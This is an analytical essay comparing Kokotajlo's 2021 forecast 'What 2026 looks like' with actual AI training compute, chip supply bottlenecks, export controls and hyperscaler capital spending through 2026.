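OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Tripling a small post-training budget was also much cheaper than tripling a large pre-training one.

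Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists some of the losses beside scores on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
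| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved from 130 to 140 with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss after its far larger pre-training run but gained only 10 points.

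xAI kept scaling up, with mixed results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

Kokotajlo's ceiling was too low for the largest training run, which is what he was predicting, but it fits the best models of 2024 and much of 2025. According to Epoch AI's essay on GPT-5, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP is 6×10^25, which is very near Kokotajlo's figure. The compute of the very largest models was growing fivefold a year over the same period.

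The cause differed from the one in "What 2026 looks like", where developers struggled to build bigger models and then gave up. Real developers had found that reinforcement learning gave a better return, and Epoch AI expected them to resume scaling once it was no longer so cheap. By one estimate, they could increase reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon take up most of a run's budget, and the whole run would then have to grow.

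### The largest runs of 2026

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. It reported "extremely wide uncertainty" because secrecy made a larger run hard to rule out.

Grok 4 is the most obvious possible exception. If training it took 5×10^26 FLOP, that was about twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, but within the range of possible values. The two runs were closer in cost than in compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. The judgement therefore looks reasonable for models released up to the end of 2025.

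The training compute of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to estimate. The LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) first guessed about 10^27 FLOP, then revised the guess to about 5×10^26. The revised guess starts from an Amazon data centre with around 500,000 Trainium 2 chips, which together could perform 1.7×10^27 8-bit operations a month. If Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% utilisation, the run used 5×10^26 FLOP. A commenter assumed 200,000 H100s or the equivalent for three months at 40% utilisation and got 1.3×10^27.

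Both calculations show what Anthropic could have done with its hardware, but neither includes direct evidence of what it did. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly raises the possibility that Mythos owed its abilities to an unusually large rise in training compute, but gives no figure for the rise.

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that the company later clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning.

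At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were therefore cheaper to train than GPT-4.5, and the training compute of at least some was probably within a factor of two of the 5×10^25 FLOP Kokotajlo gave for 2024. Five years after he wrote, a developer could reach the frontier with a run of roughly that size.

The statement covers "most" models, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos, the related Claude Fable and probably Claude Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP. He uses 3×10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3×10^26 8-bit operations, on hardware worth about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he lowered the hardware estimate to about 25,000.

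Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and said that since June Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but it also expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors.

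The estimates for Mythos deserve some scepticism because they rest on the same kind of reasoning from available hardware. Mythos may well have used more training compute than GPT-4.5, perhaps two or three times as much. There is no good evidence for a training run much above 10^27 FLOP.

OpenAI's figures for pre-training loss suggest that pre-training became important again in 2026, whatever the size of the runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began falling with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

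A lower loss can come from a larger run, but also from better data or a better design. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change of slope might be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI's test set is small and comes from the company's own code. If OpenAI's experience resembled Anthropic's, better methods explain a good part of the improvement.

### Where the rest of the compute went

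The figures above cover only the final training run. Developers spend much more on the work leading up to it, which includes testing ideas at small scale, generating training data, rehearsing parts of the large run and training models they never release.

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 show the difference in scale. Documents shown to investors that September, with projections for the last quarter, gave these amounts:

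- $3 billion for compute to train models
- $1 billion for research compute, amortised over several years
- $1.8 billion for inference

Epoch AI counted $2 billion for research, which it assumed was half of a two-year cost. This brought its total for training and research to $5 billion. The final training runs of the models released from spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost about $500 million, mostly for GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu put these runs at 9.6% of the total.

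The two-year assumption does not affect the conclusion much. Counting only the $1 billion that appears in the documents would raise the share to about 12%, and a four-year schedule would lower it to about 7%.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what has worked elsewhere, which fits MiniMax's share but not Z.ai's. In each case, final runs probably took up a somewhat higher share of actual computing than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run.

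These estimates count reinforcement learning as part of the final training run. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. There is no agreed rule on whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model trained only to write its training data, though including it could increase the total a great deal.

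No public figure splits the remaining $4.5 billion between large runs that disappointed OpenAI and routine experiments. Even GPT-4.5 was partly a disappointment, since Epoch AI thinks it likely began as an attempt at GPT-5.

Total compute budgets kept rising while the final training runs of many leading models stayed modest. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5, released in 2025, took less compute to train than its predecessor. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference.

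*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A 10^26 FLOP training run costing $140 million would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

Kokotajlo followed Cotra in measuring investment by willingness to spend on a single training run. This was sensible in 2021, but by 2025 it no longer reflected how much developers spent overall. He was right that developers would put their money into refining and experimenting with models, but he gave no sign of expecting that to cost billions of dollars a year.

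### Other forecasts of run size

Most other forecasters of the time were further off than Kokotajlo, and in the same direction.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion and 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025 | $500 million and 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 5×10^25 FLOP in 2024 | About 2.6×10^26 FLOP (GPT-4.5) |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
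| Metaculus professionals | 2022–23 | 2.9×10^25 FLOP in 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Metaculus public | 2022–23 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP in 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

The superforecasters in the XPT, a tournament on existential risk, were too low by a factor of about eleven, and events had overtaken them almost before they finished. OpenAI completed GPT-4's training in August 2022, while the tournament was under way, although nobody outside the company knew what it had cost. Their forecasts look better in FLOP. Multiplying their median cost by their median price-performance of 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar gives about 2.5×10^25, half of Kokotajlo's figure. (Medians don't strictly multiply, so this is only a rough guide.)

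Metaculus, a forecasting platform, published its forecasts in February 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. The forecast for 2025 from its selected professionals was too low by a factor of about 17, and the one from the general public by a factor of about 8. A year and a half before Metaculus published, Kokotajlo had predicted a higher figure than the professionals did, and for an earlier date.

Cotra's forecast came closest. She expected the largest run to cost twice what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 and to use slightly less compute. Kokotajlo lowered her spending figure, which made his forecast of the largest run less accurate.

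A public wager from 2022 listed milestones that its proposers doubted AI would reach by 2026. One was a training run that would cost $1 billion in hardware rental at competitive cloud prices or use more than 10^30 FLOP. No run came close to 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute. The central cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are about half the $1 billion threshold. A Mythos run of 10^27 8-bit operations would cost between $530 million and $1.05 billion at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, so only the largest guesses about the largest model of 2026 come near the threshold.

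## Chip supply, shortages and new factories

*What 2026 looks like* predicted that the largest training run of 2023 would use a significant fraction of the output of NVIDIA and other chipmakers. It also predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and that another shortage would begin in 2026.

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like" during a severe chip shortage, when carmakers were halting production lines. The US Commerce Department later reported that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Most of the scarce chips were older, simpler types, and making enough of them required more factory capacity. AI chips have had different bottlenecks, because fabricating the silicon is only one step in making them.

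### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, etches circuits onto the wafer and cuts it into *logic dies*, the parts that do the arithmetic.

A logic die also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. *DRAM* is the ordinary short-term memory in phones and laptops. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked and wired together so that data moves faster. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities.

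TSMC then joins the logic die and the memory stacks in a step called *advanced packaging*. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI chip.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. NVIDIA sells the chips to server manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, or sells them in its own servers. After delivery, chips may also wait to be installed in a data centre. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, attribute 15–22% of the cost of developing a frontier model to server components other than the AI chips and 9–13% to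 the network that links the servers.

### Which step was the bottleneck

The table shows which production step most limited the supply of AI chips in each year. The packaging figures are industry estimates that Epoch AI collected, and the HBM sales figures are Micron's estimates for the whole market. The 2026 figures come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

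| Year | Tightest step | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fabs for older chips, with no clear bottleneck specific to AI | Buyers held under 5 days' stock |
| 2022 | None clear, as the general shortage turned into a surplus | NVIDIA shipped about 769,000 of its main AI chips |
| 2023 | Packaging, most likely | 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month by the end of the year |
| 2024 | Packaging | 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month by the end of the year |
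| 2025 | Packaging at first, then HBM | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month by the end of the year; HBM sales up from $18 billion to $35 billion |
| 2026 | Memory of all kinds | DRAM revenue up 369% in a year on about 4% more shipments |

The evidence for 2023 is indirect, because Epoch AI's data on components start in 2024. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years and was still a bottleneck, according to *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* in Tom's Hardware. TSMC's rapid expansion from 2023 suggests that packaging was already in short supply then.

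In late 2024 and early 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, an advanced chip packaging technology. Packaging then became easier to obtain, but memory grew scarcer, partly because each new chip needed more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase to HBM.

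The supply of advanced logic was much less of a constraint. The same four companies used only 11% or 12% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A company that wanted more logic dies could outbid a phone maker for them, but it couldn't do the same for packaging or HBM because AI chips already took almost all of the supply.

### One training run's share of NVIDIA's output

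The best test of Kokotajlo's claim about 2023 is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on roughly 25,000 A100s in 2022 and released in 2023. That number of chips can reasonably be compared with chip output in either year.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of NVIDIA's shipments add up to about 769,000 data-centre GPUs in 2022, with part of January missing, and 1.29 million in 2023. These totals cover the A100, the H100 and the versions of both for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* (2023) gives a lower figure for 2023, but it was a projection and counts only H100s. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024) gives a higher figure, which covers all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

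| Chips counted | Number | 25,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI chips, 2022 | 769,000 | 3.3% |
| Main AI chips, 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.9% |
| H100s only, 2023 | 550,000 | 4.5% |
| All data-centre GPUs, 2023 | 3.76 million | 0.7% |

OpenAI also needed the chips for only about three months, so the run used less than 1% of the computing time that one year's chip shipments could provide over a full year.

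Later training runs used similar shares of the chips shipped. By the end of March 2024, NVIDIA had shipped nearly 1.5 million H100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of them, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. That is about 1% of the total. OpenAI probably used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 for GPT-4.5, or between 3% and 7% of the same total.

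Kokotajlo wrote "NVIDIA etc.", and the claim may hold better for Google, which trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPU chips. Google has not said how many it used. A TPU v4 performs up to 2.75×10^14 operations a second, so a run of 5×10^25 FLOP lasting 100 days at 40% utilisation would need about 53,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 263,000 TPU v4s between October 2022 and September 2023. The run would then have used the equivalent of about a fifth of that year's deliveries. The run length and utilisation are assumptions, and Google also had chips from earlier deliveries.

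For NVIDIA, the claim conflicts with Kokotajlo's cost figure. At Epoch AI's prices, the main AI chips that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 were worth about $29 billion. Even a tenth of them would have cost a developer about $2.9 billion, far more than the "hundreds of millions" that he expected a training run to cost. AI developers did leave fewer chips for other buyers, but they did so collectively, by buying far more chips than any one run required.

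### The easing that didn't come in 2024

"The chip shortage" in Kokotajlo's 2024 section could mean the general shortage of 2021 or a shortage of AI chips, and the prediction was wrong either way. Falling demand, which he had specifically ruled out as the cause, ended the general shortage sooner than he expected. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes a glut in early 2023, when memory inventories reached 31 weeks, and a return to normal by 2024.

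The supply of AI chips rose steeply, and demand kept up. NVIDIA shipped about 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024, three times as many as in 2023. The increase came mainly from more packaging capacity and a larger share of existing fabs' output. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and that fabs can easily switch to new designs. The early boom could therefore use factories that other industries had paid for.

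*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists the predicted easing of the chip shortage among the predictions that seemed least accurate. Using Wikipedia, Spicer counted seven new fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The count probably understates new capacity, because companies also expand existing sites. For example, TSMC started volume production of 3-nanometre chips, then its newest generation, in late 2022 in an extension of its Tainan complex. But a larger count would not make the prediction correct, because more logic wafers would have done little to ease a shortage of packaging.

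### How long a fab takes

CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* gives two years as the minimum time to build and equip a fab. Recent projects have taken considerably longer from announcement to production:

- TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later.
- TSMC announced its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021 and began volume production in December 2024, after about three years. It makes older types of chip.
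- Micron announced a new fab in Idaho in September 2022 and does not expect to open it before 2027.

To relieve a shortage in early 2024, a company therefore had to announce a new fab by 2021 at the latest and build it quickly. The Arizona fab was the most relevant of the three because it makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation NVIDIA uses. But it started production only at the very end of 2024, and TSMC still did the advanced packaging in Taiwan.

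In 2026, Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how quickly chip factories would be built. She said that many were in the works but nearly all were late, and that she didn't think any had been in production in 2024. The Arizona and Kumamoto factories did start production in 2024, but only weeks before the year ended.

Collier then objected more broadly that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that he used to believe this, but that better recent evidence suggested it was "a myth". He said he had predicted hundreds of millions of chatbot users and there were already billions. Collier objected that she had asked about physical things. He answered that fabs were only one of them, that he had never predicted humanoid robots everywhere, and that he had predicted no self-driving cars.

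Kokotajlo's answer is a fair defence of the 2021 forecast, which made few claims about physical construction. It does not settle the general point, because chatbots spread through phones and computers that people already owned, so their popularity is weak evidence of how long things take to build. He did not describe the better evidence in the interview.

The supply chain offers some support for Kokotajlo's forecast. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, and building and equipping a single fab takes at least about that long. Physical output can grow very quickly when a company adds equipment for a process it already runs, but Kokotajlo had counted on entirely new fabs, which are slower.

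### AI in chip design

In the forecast's 2024 section, AI has begun to design chips, which reduces the human talent and time needed. This lowers the barriers to entry and helps hardware progress continue despite the dispute between the US and China. Kokotajlo called the effect "small but growing". Google researchers had published a method that uses reinforcement learning to arrange a chip's components two months before the forecast appeared.

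Collier listed AI's impact on chip design among the things that "What 2026 looks like" overestimated, and its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed. Neither gave a measurement. If barriers to entry had fallen much, new companies would probably have a noticeable share of supply. Epoch AI estimates that four designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Google and Amazon have become important alternatives to NVIDIA, but they are among the richest companies in the world and were designing AI chips before 2021.

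Cheaper design would not have helped a new chip company much. Even a start-up with an excellent design would have needed TSMC to package its chips and one of three suppliers to sell it memory, and it would have competed for both with customers who ordered by the hundred thousand.

### Export controls

The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a miss for Kokotajlo, on the grounds that he predicted the controls for 2024. But he wrote only that a "full-on chip battle" would be under way in 2024, which was correct. The prediction was also less daring than it may look now, because the US had taxed imports of Chinese chips since 2018 and in 2020 had cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from TSMC.

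NVIDIA responded to the controls with weaker versions of its chips for the Chinese market. The A800 and H800 were as fast at arithmetic as the originals, and they made up about 16% of the main AI chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023. The US tightened its rules that October, and shipments of the two fell from about 85,000 in the third quarter to 29,000 in the fourth. Their replacement, the H20, had much less computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 show the effect:

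| Chips shipped in 2024 | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| NVIDIA H20, for China | 963,000 | 144,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 450,000 | 180,000 |

The Huawei figures are especially uncertain, and the table leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rented abroad. It also compares chips only by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, though other things matter in practice. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the controls held China back substantially.

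Kokotajlo's claim was about overall hardware progress, where the effect is hard to see. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. The price-performance of AI hardware also kept improving at a good rate, as the comparison with Cotra's assumptions showed.

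The bottlenecks help to explain this, because while packaging or memory limits production, a chip that NVIDIA can't sell in China can go to a buyer elsewhere. The controls therefore change who gets the chips more than how many TSMC makes. For example, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new controls closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 American designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply. A later US rule, described in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, allows exports of the H200 to China only if they will not reduce the capacity available to American customers.

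Without the controls, Chinese orders might have persuaded memory makers to expand sooner, and Chinese fabs with unrestricted access to foreign equipment might have added to world supply. Restrictions on Chinese memory makers may also be making the 2026 shortage a little worse. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Apple has asked for permission to use Chinese memory in some products, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Kokotajlo's prediction that the dispute "isn't really slowing down overall hardware progress much" still looks right for the world as a whole, though AI-assisted design, which he gave as the reason, probably contributed little.

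### The shortage of 2026

The 2026 shortage is mainly in memory, and it extends well beyond AI. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that the price of a basic DRAM chip for laptops set its nineteenth monthly record in a row that month and was more than twice its level a year earlier. Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, while shipments rose 4%, so the average price, including HBM, reached about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

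HBM is made of DRAM, so the two compete for the same factories. The three main suppliers have shifted production to HBM, which is more profitable, leaving less memory for other buyers. A projection in CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts data centres' share of the world's memory output at about 70% in 2026, though other estimates are as low as 50%. OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of global output, for its Stargate data-centre project. Dell planned to raise PC prices by 15% to 20%, and carmakers and telecoms companies have complained to the US government.

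Computing capacity is also short, although it has grown greatly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. The spare factory capacity that supplied the early boom has largely gone. Packaging is becoming less of a constraint, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a projection that TSMC's shortfall will narrow from about 20% to about 10% over the year. Logic chips may become the next constraint, because NVIDIA's Rubin generation moves to the 3-nanometre process, where AI companies will need a larger share of the wafers.

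In Kokotajlo's story, a new shortage begins just as chipmakers think supply has caught up with demand. The memory chip market has followed a very similar sequence. It went from a glut in 2023 to normal conditions in 2024, and spot prices began to rise sharply in May 2025. As in the story, the main cause is that demand for AI has grown faster than manufacturers can expand supply.

"What 2026 looks like" describes a "bewildering" number of new fabs and does not predict suppliers' reluctance to build. IDC (2026) attributes part of the real shortage to deliberate restraint by memory makers, who have put profit ahead of volume. After the losses of 2023, they had good reason to fear another glut. A memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion, and its owner has to commit the money years before knowing what the chips will sell for.

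Fab building has picked up since. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new plants in South Korea over the coming years, and Micron is building in Idaho and New York. Some customers were so short of high-bandwidth memory that they reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. This is broadly the wave of investment Kokotajlo described, but much of it is still being planned.

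Most forecasters expect the memory shortage to ease in 2028. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, expects no real rebalancing before then, and Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, calls 2028 the likely turning point, as new plants increase production. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, told Fortune that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that balance was unlikely before late 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply even in 2030. Both men run companies that sell memory, so they have some interest in convincing customers that prices will stay high.

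## Capital spending on data centres

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital spending is the usual measure of the AI boom, but the companies count it in different ways, and some of it is unrelated to AI.

### What capex buys and how companies count it

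Most of the money goes on computers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Alphabet's breakdown of its infrastructure spending for the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years.

Besides computing, Amazon's total covers warehouses, delivery trucks and, as D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, robots and satellites. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, published by Platformonomics, puts the 2025 capex of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at $96.5 billion out of $134.7 billion for the whole company. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would pay for AI infrastructure, according to Silicon Canals, which works out at roughly $540 billion for the four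 largest companies.

The main accounting difference concerns finance leases. In a finance lease, a company rents equipment for much of its useful life on terms close to buying it with a loan. If a company leases $10 billion of servers for five years, the lease can affect its capex in three ways:

- Cash purchases only: nothing
- Cash purchases plus new finance leases: $10 billion in the first year
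- Cash purchases plus repayments of lease principal: about $2 billion a year for five years

Meta includes lease repayments in its reported capex, while Platformonomics adds new leases. How leases are counted matters most for Microsoft, which acquired about $29 billion of its $118 billion of new assets in 2025 through finance leases. Alphabet doesn't use finance leases. To keep its series consistent, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* counts cash purchases and new finance leases, using figures from the companies' regulatory filings.

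In 2025, Amazon's operations produced $139.5 billion in cash. Amazon reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion, which is what remained after purchases of property and equipment, so those purchases came to $128.3 billion. Platformonomics' figure is about $6 billion higher because it includes leases, and because Amazon's figure subtracts incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales.

These measures all exclude purchases that a company has promised but not yet made. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that had not started. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments stretch past 2031. Some of the money is for energy and inventory, so it will not become capex.

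Some data centres also do not appear in the tenant's capex at all. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining 80%, about $33 billion. Platformonomics reports that Meta guaranteed those investors' returns on the Louisiana project in case it does not renew the lease, so Meta still bears much of the risk.

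### From $130 billion to more than $700 billion

The table shows total capex for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The 2020 figure comes from Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. The figures for 2021 to 2023 are rounded sums of the cash purchases reported in the companies' filings. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are Platformonomics' totals, which include new finance leases.

| Year | Four-company capex |
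|---|---|
| 2020 | $94 billion |
| 2021 | About $130 billion |
| 2022 | About $150 billion |
| 2023 | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (company guidance in October) |

Spending was flat in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Meta and AWS both cut back, and according to Platformonomics, Google took more than a year after the release to speed up its building noticeably. Spending then grew almost fivefold in three years, or about 70% a year.

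Epoch AI found that capital spending by five companies, including Oracle, grew at the same rate from GPT-4's release to the end of 2025. It estimated that they spent nearly $500 billion in 2025 and would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Company statements and analysts' projections for 2026 were lower at the time, but the companies then raised their plans. Oracle would need to spend only $30–50 billion for the five to match the trend.

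The third quarter of 2026 was the largest so far:

| Company | Capex, July–September | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
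| Total | $210.2 billion | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is 84% higher than a year earlier, and the companies' own figures support it. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the same amount for Meta, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same amounts for Alphabet and Microsoft. The only discrepancy is at Amazon, where *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports $75.9 billion, which would lower the total to about $207 billion. Fitzgerald's higher figure includes finance leases.

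Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion but cut that by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta kept their plans or raised the lower end of their planned ranges. All early guidance for 2027 points to further increases, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

### Why the total is so much larger than one training run

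A training run that costs $300 million, within the range Kokotajlo gave for 2023, is about 0.04% of the four companies' $730 billion, or less than four hours of their spending. This compares the rental price of a run with the purchase price of equipment, but the share is still small if the whole cluster is bought. At $40,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s, the most that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.5, would cost $4 billion, or 0.5% of the total.

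The developers that do the largest training runs use only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The world total was about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips go into use three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months.

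These shares are for the end of the year. OpenAI's share was smaller a year earlier, so the three companies' average share over 2025 was probably lower than at year-end.

Final training runs also use only a small part of these developers' compute. They accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. If the share was the same at all three companies in 2025, final runs used at most 2% or 3% of the world's AI capacity. The rest of the developers' compute went to experiments, unreleased models and inference.

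Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's rough guess is that their frontier AI groups used only half of that share. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Instagram's feed algorithms are large transformers, and they were a big source of demand for chips before chatbots became popular.

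Smaller AI developers and companies running open-weight models use much of the remaining compute. Hyperscalers also build for ordinary cloud customers, who rent storage, databases and general computing. AWS's sales were $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of the older cloud services, so even Amazon could not clearly separate its capital spending on AI from the rest.

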